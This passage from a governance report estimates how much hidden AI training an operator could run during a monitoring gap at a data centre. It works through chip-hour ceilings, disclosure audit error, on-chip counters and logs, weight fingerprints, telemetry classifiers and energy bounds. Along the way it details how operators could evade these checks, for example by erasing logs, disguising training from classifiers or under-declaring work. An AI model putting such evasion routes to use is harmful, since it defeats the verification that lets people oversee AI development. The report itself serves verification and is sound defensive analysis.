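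Subtracting a chip-hour is justified only if the chip could not have done other work during that hour. Chips that serve models often use little of their arithmetic capacity because they spend so much time moving weights through memory. If serving used 10% of the peak rate, a chip might be fully booked according to the logs and still have spare capacity. At that rate, subtracting only the arithmetic in the confirmed requests would leave about 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, even if every request were genuine. The true remainder is probably much closer to the figure from subtracting whole chip-hours, since a second job would compete for the same memory and slow the service down. But Erben and colleagues point out that utilisation readings cannot distinguish between two programs sharing one GPU, so the verifier needs other evidence that each chip was running only one program.

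### Compute disclosures in November 2026

Two proposals published in November 2026 would apply this kind of accounting to whole companies to slow the development of more capable AI. Both come from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computation goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would confirm that the computation they can see matches the reported shares, and that there is no further computation they cannot see. A monitoring gap makes the second check harder because it temporarily hides chips that the auditors already know about.

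*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its use of compute. The company would log every job in a database, with the GPU-hours used, the type of GPU, the time, the person or account responsible, and the model or data involved. It would convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It would then publish each category's share of the total, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% is idle.

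Idle chips include spares kept ready to replace failed ones, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. Every large operator has some, but a monitoring gap is also easiest to miss in this category. If a company calculated idle time by subtracting logged jobs from the total, chips whose logs had failed would appear to have done nothing. At the example site, one day without records would be about 7% of a two-week reporting period, the same as the idle share in Dean and Larsen's example. Three days would be 21% and would stand out. Over a year, 7% of the site's capacity is about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so an auditor needs positive evidence that chips reported as idle were not running.

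Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that auditing with additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has yet built such a system. Larsen and Dean (2026) reposted the proposal a day later and wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

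Even if they are right about the 6%, an error of that size leaves room for a lot of training. Running at 40% utilisation for a year, the example site could perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. If the error is a share of all the computation there, 6% is about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than seven times the EU threshold and three-quarters of SB 53's. That is equivalent to 22 days of the entire site's computation, or 6,000 chips running all year. For a company with ten times as many chips, the same percentage would be 7.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A 6% error may well be acceptable for checking whether a company has cut its research from 64% of its computation to 20%, which is the kind of change Dean and Larsen want to see, but it is far too large for ruling out a single run above a fixed threshold.

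Companies have begun to publish figures of this kind. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and the company estimated in its stock market filing that less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as a public measure and announced plans to embed outside evaluators in the company to monitor it. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of research computation in the week of 13 to 20 July, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). An audit error of 6% of all computation would be larger than the entire amount used for safety work.

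### What the ceiling assumes

Some of the assumptions make the ceiling too high. One is that every chip trains from the moment monitoring fails until it resumes. An operator surprised by a fault would need time to move customers elsewhere and load a training job, though one who had planned the gap could have everything ready. Training also needs fast links between chips. Companies can spread serving over many smaller sites, so the links at a site built only for serving may be too slow for a run on 100,000 chips, and utilisation would then be well below 40%. Hardware failures also reduce the total, but only slightly. Frequent failures in the Llama 3 run lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

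Other mistakes make the ceiling too low. The verifier may date the gap from the first complaint when monitoring had stopped weeks earlier, as happened at Cloud.gov. The operator may have replaced some H100s with newer, faster chips. A record of the site's electricity use can expose some of these errors, because the verifier can use it to calculate a limit on the computation that does not depend on the chip count.

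An incorrect chip count is the most serious problem, because its effect continues after monitoring resumes. If the verifier has missed 10,000 chips, the ceiling for the 72-hour gap is only 10% too low, but nobody monitors those chips outside the gap either. In a year they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the whole site could do in ten 72-hour gaps.

Inspectors can correct the count at a known site, but it is much harder to know whether the operator has more chips elsewhere. The world's AI chips total about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the example site holds about half a percent of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China in general, and 3.36 million belong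 to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weakest point of any agreement as training becomes more efficient, because smaller sites use less power, employ fewer people and look more like ordinary buildings. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. An operator could use a hidden site just below that size to continue a run between monitoring gaps at its declared site.

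## What the chips still hold afterwards

A ceiling calculated from chips and hours doesn't account for the records servers made during the gap. Some of those records remain afterwards, and a verifier who can read them may be able to show that the chips did much less than the ceiling allows. How much remains depends largely on whether the servers have restarted since. A reboot clears a server's working memory, and some counters also return to zero whenever the operating system reloads the driver, the software that controls the GPU.

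### Accelerator memory

During training, each chip's memory holds part of the model's weights, so a copy of that memory would be the most direct evidence of a run. But the memory loses its contents soon after the power goes, and they are unlikely to survive a restart either. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, its standard tool for querying GPUs, describes a scrub of the memory when the driver starts with error correction on, which probably overwrites whatever an earlier program left. Even without a restart, the next job writes its own data over the old contents. In practice, a verifier would have to copy the memory while the job was still running.

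### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA GPUs have a small permanent store, the InfoROM, which holds configuration data and a few running totals. One total counts memory errors, which occur when bits flip. The chip detects most of these errors and corrects many of them. The driver keeps one count since it last loaded and another for the life of the chip. NVIDIA's tool has no option to clear the lifetime count on chips since the Ampere generation of 2020. If that count rose during the gap, the chip had power and its memory was working. But errors are too rare and irregular to measure how much work the chip did, and many busy chips will have none. The count can also be wrong. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a lifetime count of over 18 quintillion errors, caused by a miscalculation that a driver update fixed.

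A more useful lifetime total is the number of seconds the GPU has had its driver loaded. Every product with an InfoROM can report it, according to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, a reference for programmers. Ordinary computing on these GPUs needs the driver, so the increase between two readings is the longest the chip could have been computing in that time. If the total rose by 20,000 seconds over the 72-hour gap, the chip could have trained for at most about five and a half hours, and its share of the ceiling would fall by 92%. But the driver on a busy server normally stays loaded even when a particular chip is idle, so in most cases the total would rise by the full 72 hours and leave the ceiling unchanged. The total also depends on software that the operator controls.

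The same reference lists a counter for the energy a GPU has used since its driver last reloaded. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the operator has turned on "persistence mode", which turns off at every reboot. Without that mode, the counter can reset each time a program runs. A low reading after a gap could therefore mean that the chip was idle or that the driver reloaded recently.

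NVIDIA's list of readings for the DGX GB200, a system that fills a whole rack, includes two energy totals for each power supply, one since it last started and one over its lifetime. A verifier could subtract a lifetime reading taken before the gap from one taken after it to find how much energy passed through the supply in between. This figure covers everything the supply feeds, not only the GPUs. A replacement supply has its own total, so the verifier would also need to check serial numbers.

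The list also includes the total time a GPU's computing units have been in use and the time of the last reset. NVIDIA doesn't describe many of these readings and suggests using their names as a guide. If the total survives a restart, it is the closest thing to a usage meter in current hardware, although it would include time spent on serving as well as training. The reset time can help the verifier work out whether another counter started over during the gap.

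### Logs and drives

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors power, temperature and hardware faults. Its event log usually survives a restart. The log might show that a server shut down at 02:10 and started again at 05:40, so it could not have done any work in between, but the log does not record which programs ran. According to NVIDIA's *System Log*, which covers the controller on the company's BlueField network cards, each new event replaces the oldest one once the log is full. Entries in this log may not be numbered consecutively, so a missing number does not prove that anyone deleted an entry.

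Log entries are easy to delete. NVIDIA's *System Logs* lists clearing them among an administrator's ordinary tasks, and Dell's *How to View or Clear the System event log* gives a single command for it. Users of NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers can also erase the audit log, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*.

The server's main operating system logs restarts, logins, driver loads and some GPU faults. These logs are stored on a drive and survive a restart, but the system deletes old entries to save space, and anyone with administrator rights can edit them. The driver can also keep statistics on each program that has used the GPU, including how long it ran. These would be very informative after a gap, but the operator has to switch the feature on. The driver keeps records for only a fixed number of programs before overwriting the oldest, and NVIDIA's tool lets an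 administrator clear them.

Job-scheduler records are normally stored on a different machine, so restarting a GPU server doesn't erase them. On the GB200, NVIDIA's management software can record how long each job ran, how many GPUs it had, how much power they drew and how much data passed between them. An accurate record of this kind would nearly settle what happened during a gap in outside monitoring, but the operator controls it, as with other usage logs.

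Solid-state drives that follow NVMe, the standard for most server drives, keep a lifetime count of the data written to them. Ordinary commands do not reset this count. Saving checkpoints during training adds to it, but so do logs and temporary files, and large clusters often save their checkpoints to shared storage instead.

| Record | After a restart | How long it lasts | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
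| Accelerator memory | Lost | Until the next job or loss of power | Operator |
| GPU energy counter | Starts again | Until the driver reloads | Anyone who controls the driver |
| Lifetime error count and driver time | Kept | Life of the chip | Anyone who can defeat the driver or firmware |
| Lifetime energy of a power supply | Probably kept | Life of the supply | Anyone who controls its firmware |
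| Management controller's log | Kept | Until newer events replace it | Administrator |
| Operating system's logs | Kept | Often weeks | Administrator |
| Job-scheduler records | Kept on another machine | As long as the operator chooses | Operator |
| Drive's write total | Kept | Life of the drive | Anyone who controls its firmware |

Manufacturers designed these records to help owners find faults, and an owner using them that way has no reason to falsify them. A verifier who suspects the owner can trust the records much less. Copying the lifetime totals before the gap helps, because a later reading alone doesn't show how much of each total was added during the gap.

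### Chip ageing as a usage meter

Transistors become slightly slower with use, as voltage and heat wear them down. In principle, a verifier could estimate a chip's past use from this wear, which is harder to reset than a counter. Hardware engineers have built sensors that measure this wear to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. In these sensors, one small circuit ages along with the chip while an identical one stays switched off most of the time, so the difference in speed grows with use.

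Such sensors can separate a new chip from one with substantial use, but a few days of use adds far too little wear for them to detect. Chips slow down quickly at first and then more gradually. In a common model, the slowdown grows with roughly the sixth root of the time under stress, so after a year of constant use, another 72 hours would increase the slowdown by only about 0.14%. If the chip had lost 3% of its speed, that would be a further loss of about 0.004%, which is smaller than the effect of ordinary temperature changes. Part of the wear also reverses when the chip rests. Voltage and heat cause the wear, so a chip also ages when it serves models or simulates the climate.

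Ageing might still help a verifier check how many chips were used. If an operator declared that 10,000 chips had been in storage since delivery, signs of a year's wear would contradict that. Detecting the wear would require suitable sensors in the chips or careful measurements from when they were new.

### Fingerprints of the weights

None of these counters and logs identifies a model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a three-step design in which the chips would keep traces of the models they trained.

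1. The chip's firmware, the low-level software built into it, pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory to the operator's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy. This hash is the fingerprint, and it goes into permanent memory on the chip that only the firmware can write to. The random timing prevents the operator from preparing for the copy.
2. An inspector selects chips at random. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored fingerprints and looks for signs of physical tampering. This can happen at the data centre or at a neutral site, and the operator can remove storage drives before sending a server there.
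3. The operator accounts for each fingerprint by producing the record of the training that led to those weights, and the verifier tests whether the two match.

A chip normally holds only a slice of a large model, but even a slice contains millions or billions of numbers, so two different training runs are extremely unlikely to produce the same one. The inspector sees only the hash, not the weights. Shavit would treat a refusal to explain a hash as a sign of guilt, as auditors do when a company refuses to show its accounts.

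The design suits monitoring gaps because a fingerprint stored on the chip does not depend on a network or a central database. It would have survived most of the cloud failures in which an upload or a storage system broke down. Shavit also describes a version in which the chip signs each fingerprint, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. A chip that lost its connection would then stop at its next fingerprint. This would limit unrecorded training, but an honest operator would also lose working time whenever the network failed.

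### How many chips to inspect

Suppose a share f of the chips took part in a run and an inspector examines n chips at random. Each chip has a probability of 1 − f of being uninvolved, so the chance of finding at least one that took part is

detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 10% of the chips took part, a sample of 44 gives the inspector a 99% chance of detection. If only 1% took part, the inspector needs to sample 459. These sample sizes are almost the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

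This assumes that every chip in the run holds a fingerprint from it, which is reasonable for a run of several months but not for a short gap. In Shavit's worked example, each chip saves a fingerprint once every ten days on average. The chance that it saves at least one in t days is then 1 − e^(−t/10), or 26% for 72 hours and 0.8% for two hours. The share of chips that would hold evidence is f multiplied by this chance, so the sample has to be larger.

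| Length of training | Sample needed if all chips took part | Sample needed if 10% took part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 553 | about 5,550 |
| 72 hours | 16 | 176 |
| 30 days | 2 | 47 |

More frequent fingerprints would reduce these numbers, but they would also slow training, because the other chips in a run have to wait while one is paused. At 100,000 chips, one fingerprint per chip every ten days means a pause somewhere in the cluster about every nine seconds. If each pause held up the whole run for half a second, the operator would lose about 6% of its training time. With daily fingerprints, it would lose more than half. Shavit therefore recommends the lowest rate that still catches the runs that matter. A rate chosen to catch runs lasting months will be poor at catching a two-hour run.

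Violations are also harder to prove when the rules set a compute threshold, because a fingerprint from early in a run shows a model that has not yet passed the limit, and the operator can reply that training stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit. A new run that only just reached the EU threshold by the end of the 72-hour gap would leave almost no fingerprints from above the threshold. This problem disappears if the rules ban all training at the site, since any fingerprint from a training run would be enough to prove a violation.

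The inspections look practical for large runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. Covering ten million chips around the world, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Shavit made this projection in 2023, and the world's chips in 2026 still have only about two-thirds of the computing power it assumed. Catching a run of GPT-3's size (3 × 10^23 FLOP) would take about 30 times as many inspections for the same stock of chips.

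### Which parts of the design exist

Chips already have several of the components. NVIDIA GPUs have permanent storage and a unique serial number that matches the one printed on the board. NVIDIA has also used firmware to limit how well some of its GPUs could mine cryptocurrency, which Shavit cites as a precedent for enforcing rules this way. Software can use NVIDIA's programming interface to request an attestation report, a signed statement about the chip's firmware and settings. The report shows the chip's state at the time of the request and contains no history of its work.

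No chipmaker is known to have produced the logging firmware. The hardware would have to reject any firmware without an approved signature, as well as older approved versions that lacked the logging function. An operator with unlimited physical access could still break these protections, so Shavit relies on inspectors to find the damage and suggests packaging that makes tampering visible. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features and may be impossible to upgrade.

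The firmware would also have to find the weights, which different programs store in different parts of memory, and recognise when a chip is being used for training. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell these apart from training. Until such a method existed, some chips would have to be exempt, and the verifier could vouch only for the rest.

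### Recognising training from telemetry

Researchers have made progress on that last problem since 2023. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari reported on a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories. It uses nine telemetry readings, which they took once a second during 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

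The classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training when it had 30 seconds of readings. It was almost as accurate with five seconds, so even a fragment of telemetry from a gap could be informative. It was at least 99.8% accurate on undisguised work from a GPU model missing from its training examples, which would help at a site that had just installed new chips.

Deliberate disguise made the task harder. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier recognised it every time. For the hardest workloads, they let the evader study an earlier version of the classifier, then tested the retrained version on a disguise it had not been trained on. It detected 43% to 87% of these workloads. It caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used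 several GPUs, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but no test used more than eight GPUs.

The false-alarm rate was about 3%. If all 100,000 chips at the example site were serving models, about 3,000 would be wrongly flagged at any moment. A verifier would therefore need to look for large groups of chips flagged together for hours. Even this would not be conclusive, because the errors may not be independent. If one popular model produced readings like those of training, every chip serving it could be flagged all day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so a verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before flagging a chip, but would then miss more training.

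### Keeping telemetry through a gap

The classifier is useful after a gap only if the server stored the readings locally. The readings take little space. At four bytes each, nine readings a second for 72 hours come to about 9 MB per chip, or less than one terabyte for the whole example site.

Forgery is much harder to deal with. The classifier's results hold only if nobody can falsify the readings, and Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a real system would need. The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the operator's software cannot change, and a key built into the hardware must sign them. The machine must also check at start-up that the monitoring program is genuine, since a modified copy could label all work as serving.

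A signature does not show when the chip took a reading, so an operator might try to pass off telemetry from a quiet day as a record of the gap. Normally the verifier can prevent this by regularly sending the chip a new random number to include in what it signs, but no new numbers arrive if the gap comes from a broken connection. The chip would then need to number its stored readings with a protected counter that can only go up, so that the verifier could check for missing numbers between the last reading before the gap and the first one after it. Stored readings from an external power probe would need the same protection.

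### Today's chips and proposed meters

With current hardware, an honest operator can often show that a chip was switched off or had no driver loaded, and lifetime energy totals may show that a rack did little work. Showing what a busy chip was doing is much harder. If the chip spent the whole gap with its driver loaded and drawing full power, the traces left on it fit serving a model as well as they fit training one. The operator would then have to rely on job records, which the verifier may not trust. A dishonest operator could also erase the logs and blame routine maintenance.

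A protected meter that counted a chip's operations would reduce this uncertainty. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examines 20 mechanisms and finds that such meters still need research and have no working prototypes. The H100 already has performance counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile operator. The counters could be enough for domestic rules where cloud companies cooperate.

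Newer designs build in more protection. One spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of its area, and each block deducts completed work from an allowance. This would be particularly useful during monitoring gaps, because the chip could not exceed its remaining allowance even if all outside monitoring failed. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to check everything going in and out. That is easier to protect physically, but it creates a single point of failure, and nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip down.

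Ansari cites an estimate that the technology would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Work that began now would therefore become useful sometime between about 2032 and 2034. Until then, many sites would have a mixture of old and new chips, and the verifier would still have to apply the full ceiling to the old ones.

Even a perfect meter would measure only how much computation the chips did. If the meters at the example site showed a total of 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the 72-hour gap, the operator could not have trained a new model past the EU threshold during it. But that would be enough computation for the kind of reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek's underlying model into R1-Zero. To rule that out, the verifier would also need signed telemetry showing what kind of work the chips did, or fingerprints showing which weights they held.

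## What energy use says about the amount of computation

Every operation on a chip uses electricity, which a supplier bills for, so a monitoring failure inside a data centre rarely destroys every record of the site's energy use. These records can be strong evidence that chips were switched off, but they are much weaker evidence of how much computation a running site did, because the energy used per operation can vary more than twentyfold.

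### Energy records that outlive an outage

The most dependable record is usually the utility company's billing meter. It works without the operator's network or software, and the utility has its own reasons for keeping the data. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, reports that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States are smart meters, which record use every 15 minutes or every hour. Over a 72-hour gap, 288 quarter-hour readings would show how much energy the site used and roughly when, but they would average out the once-a-second rhythm that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses to recognise training.

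The requirements can be stricter where a grid operator reads the meter. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, settles payments in 15-minute intervals, as Moorty notes in a presentation on data centres built beside power plants. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) requires the meters ERCOT reads to keep their data through a power cut. These meters also log power losses, reprogramming and changes to the clock, so a verifier could check the logs for signs of interference. The clock may drift by no more than two minutes a week.

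Meter error is a minor problem. According to Parshall, meters made for large customers are accurate to 0.2% or better, although the transformers that connect them to the line add some error. At a site drawing 110 MW, 0.2% is 220 kW, about what 200 H100s need.

Grid companies are also starting to record data centres' power use more closely, for reasons unrelated to AI rules. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a line fault in Virginia in 2024 led to a 1.5-gigawatt drop in data centre demand within 82 seconds. Sudden changes of that size can destabilise a grid. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which asks transmission line owners to install recorders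 for data centres. These would record continuously at low resolution and in more detail during faults. Following the alert is voluntary, and how long the recorders keep data will vary by site, so a verifier would need to request the data quickly.

Binding rules for such sites may follow. Savalia reports in *Power Magazine* that in July 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file standards for them by 31 December. The draft criteria cover sites with a connected load of at least 20 MW, enough to power a little under 20,000 H100s. Uptime Intelligence (2026) reports that one of three preliminary draft standards deals with monitoring during disturbances.

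Most of the operator's on-site building management systems, backup power supplies, generators and cooling equipment keep logs. The cooling logs are a useful cross-check because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. But the operator decides how often these systems take readings and how long to keep the data. Vercellino and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies rarely disclose such data, which they consider commercially sensitive, and that companies leasing out shared data centres often know little about how much power each rack uses.

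| Record | Usual interval | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter | 15 minutes or an hour | Utility or grid operator |
| Grid disturbance recorder | Continuous, with more detail during faults | Owner of the transmission line |
| US reports on electricity generated on site | Monthly | Government energy statistics agency |
| Building, generator and cooling logs | Chosen by the operator | Operator |

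A site that generates its own electricity leaves less evidence on the billing meter. Parshall points out that the grid operator still meters any electricity the site exports and that US power plants report their output every month. But a monthly total would help little with a 72-hour gap. A site with no grid connection has no utility meter. Texas RE's *Large Computational Loads* (2026), a presentation from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes a proposal to exempt fully off-grid projects from federal power regulation. A verifier would have to install a protected meter at such a site in advance.

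### Why energy does not convert directly into operations

Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to estimate a site's total computation, then checking that the declared work adds up to that amount. If every operation used the same amount of energy, the estimate would simply be the total energy divided by the energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much the energy per operation varies on the NVIDIA A100, the generation before the H100.

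The energy used by a single operation is measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A chip doing 100 trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each uses 100 watts on them. In the A100 tests, energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ to 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25. Part of the difference comes from baseline power, which these figures spread over the operations.

The number format had the largest effect on energy use, changing it by a factor of 13.5 when the other conditions were held constant. A chip uses energy whenever it charges the circuits that represent ones and zeros, and a 32-bit number involves many more of these circuits than an 8-bit number.

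The energy per operation also depends on the values being multiplied. If successive numbers have similar patterns of ones and zeros, fewer circuits switch, and each operation uses less energy. This changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. Neither a billing meter nor a power sensor on the rack can measure which values a chip multiplied.

Moving data also takes energy, especially from the chip's main memory rather than the small memory next to the arithmetic circuits. This made only a 4% difference in the A100 tests because the chip used each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in work limited by memory. Serving a model is often limited by memory, so 4% is probably too low for a site that serves models.

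The energy a chip uses for a given computation rises with the square of its voltage, and chips raise their voltage to run at higher clock speeds. A computation uses about 1.5 times as much energy at 10% above the normal voltage as at 10% below it. This figure comes from general knowledge of chips, because the computing centre that hosted the tests did not let the researchers set the clock speed.

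An honest operator changes most of these things during normal work. A high energy total may therefore mean more computation, or the same amount of computation on data that takes more energy to process.

The count of operations is ambiguous as well. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that takes less memory than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The energy total reflects the larger number. A verifier who didn't know about the repeated calculations might suspect a hidden run, and a dishonest operator could pass off a hidden run as repeated calculations.

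### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Kimpson and colleagues ask how much hidden computation could have taken place without making the energy total look suspicious. They start from a simple model of a chip's power draw:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power that the chip draws without doing any arithmetic. Added up over the whole gap, the energy has three parts:

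total energy = declared operations × their cost + hidden operations × their cost + overhead energy

The verifier knows the total energy used, is assumed to know the number of declared operations, and knows everything else only within a range. An honest run could have used as much as the most energy the declared operations could plausibly need plus the highest plausible overhead, so the verifier can flag the run only if the total is above that sum.

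Now suppose the declared work and the overhead actually used as little energy as possible. The difference between what they could have used and what they did use is available for hidden work. Dividing it by the lowest cost of a hidden operation gives the energy limit:

hidden operations = (range of declared cost × declared operations + range of overhead energy) ÷ lowest hidden cost

More declared work means more uncertainty about its energy, which leaves more room for hidden work.

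The capacity limit comes from the time available. If the declared work needs a share h of the chip's peak capacity, at most 1 − h is left. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, so the limit is γ(1 − h), where γ (gamma) is the peak rate of the hidden work's format divided by that of the declared work's format. With 16-bit declared work, γ is 1 for 16-bit hidden work and 2 for 8-bit hidden work on an A100.

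Both limits become easier to compare as shares of the chip's peak capacity in the declared format:

energy limit = h × (range of declared cost ÷ hidden cost) + range of overhead power ÷ (hidden cost × peak rate)

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The hidden share β (beta) is the smaller of the energy limit and the capacity limit. As h increases, the energy limit rises and the capacity limit falls, so β is largest where they meet. A verifier who wants a figure that holds for any amount of declared work has to use this largest value.

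All of this assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm. During a monitoring gap, the declaration may be the operator's own logs. If the logs describe serving work that never happened, all the energy and chip time attributed to that work were available for something else. The verifier therefore has to check the logs before using the formula, for example by re-running a sample of the requests.

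### One case by hand

Suppose the declared work and any hidden work both used 16-bit numbers. The A100's published peak for that format is 312 trillion operations a second. In the tests, declared work used between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation. The minimum for hidden work was lower, at 0.76 pJ per operation, because the chip was already on and the extra work added no baseline power. The overhead was between 59.8 and 101.0 watts.

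At 0.76 pJ each, 312 trillion operations a second would need 237 watts. The two limits are then:

energy limit = (1.09 ÷ 0.76) × h + 41.2 ÷ 237 = 1.43h + 0.17

capacity limit = 1 − h

They meet when h is 0.34, which makes β 0.66.

A calculation in watts gives the same result. At 34% of its peak rate, the chip does 106 trillion declared operations a second. An uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation comes to about 116 watts, and the overhead adds another 41. The total of 157 watts is enough for 206 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.76 pJ each, or 66% of the peak. An operator could therefore run a chip at full capacity and declare only a third of that, and the energy total alone would not show that the declaration was false.

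The limit is lower when the operator declares less work. It is 0.32 at h = 0.10, and uncertainty about the idle power keeps it at 0.17 even when the operator declares no work.

### The measured range

In the worst case, β is 1.16. The declared work is the same 16-bit work, but the hidden work is done in 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 pJ each and run at twice the peak rate. Because β is measured against the chip's 16-bit capacity, a value above 1 means the meter reading is consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could do in the whole period with 16-bit numbers.

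These are upper limits, and real hardware may not allow so much hidden work. The formula assumes the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work, but it may be impossible to combine all three in one schedule. To find out how much of the limit an operator could use, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of ten-second tests on another A100. Both tests in a pair contained the same declared work and used almost the same energy, but one also contained undeclared work.

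The largest amount of undeclared work that passed the energy check was 41% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The declared work in that test took about 22% of capacity, and the formula gives a limit of 72% for that case. If a verifier knows only the total energy and the declared number format, the true worst case therefore lies between 41% and 116%. Even at 41%, a system meant to detect hidden training would miss a large amount of computation.

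The tests used the chip's own energy counter in a laboratory, where nobody had a reason to falsify it. An external meter would be harder to falsify, but it would also measure power-supply losses and cooling energy, which would make the overhead less certain. In a whole data centre, the operator can also choose how to spread the declared work across thousands of chips, a problem for which Kimpson and colleagues have no formula yet.

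### Checks that narrow the range

A verifier can reduce the worst case from 1.16 to 0.059 by obtaining more information in steps. Each step reduces one uncertainty in the formula and depends on the steps before it.

The first step is to re-run the declared work on trusted chips and measure how much energy it uses. This replaces the range of 1.09 pJ with the small difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which brings β down to 0.34. Measurements on three more A100s agreed with those on the first to within 2–3%, so the assumption is reasonable for chips of the same model. If the two parties used chips from different manufacturers, the difference might be 0.2 pJ, and β would be about 0.54.

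This step works only if the verifier also knows what clock speed the operator's chips ran at and how data moved through their memory. Without the clock speed, the voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5, and β would stay at about 1. Nobody has a ready method for establishing the clock speed. The chip could report it in a signed record, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio signal. Any of these would help with a past gap only if it was already in place and kept working when the other monitoring failed.

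The second step is to assume that the hidden work was useful. The 0.51 pJ figure comes from arithmetic that produces nothing of value, which would be pointless to hide. In a more realistic test, Kimpson and colleagues ran text through a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, using mostly 8-bit numbers. This used at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times as much, which lowers β to 0.071. This is the largest improvement relative to the previous step, but also one of the easiest to question, because the tests covered only two versions of one kind of layer and resemble serving a model more than training one. The researchers do not claim that all useful computation takes this much energy.

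The third step removes some of the uncertainty about overhead. The lowest idle reading came from a chip with no program loaded, but a chip that was busy throughout the gap must have had a program and its data in memory. Excluding readings from chips with no program loaded reduces the width of the overhead range from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and lowers β to 0.059.

Overhead accounts for about 70% of what remains. If a trusted sensor at the site measured it directly, β would fall to about 0.03. This measurement may be a better target for further work than the second step, because the second step relies on a guess about what the operator wanted to do.

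### The 72-hour example

At their full 16-bit rate, the 100,000 H100s at the example site could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 72 hours. Multiplying this by β gives the amount of hidden work that the energy records could not rule out. The results are only illustrative, because β comes from measurements on single A100s, and H100s use different amounts of energy for the same operations.

| Information or assumption | β | Operations not excluded in 72 hours |
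|---|---|---|
| Energy total and declared format, 8-bit hidden work | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| The same, but 16-bit hidden work | 0.66 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Largest hidden share shown in a test | 0.41 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Declared work re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| All the checks and assumptions above | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

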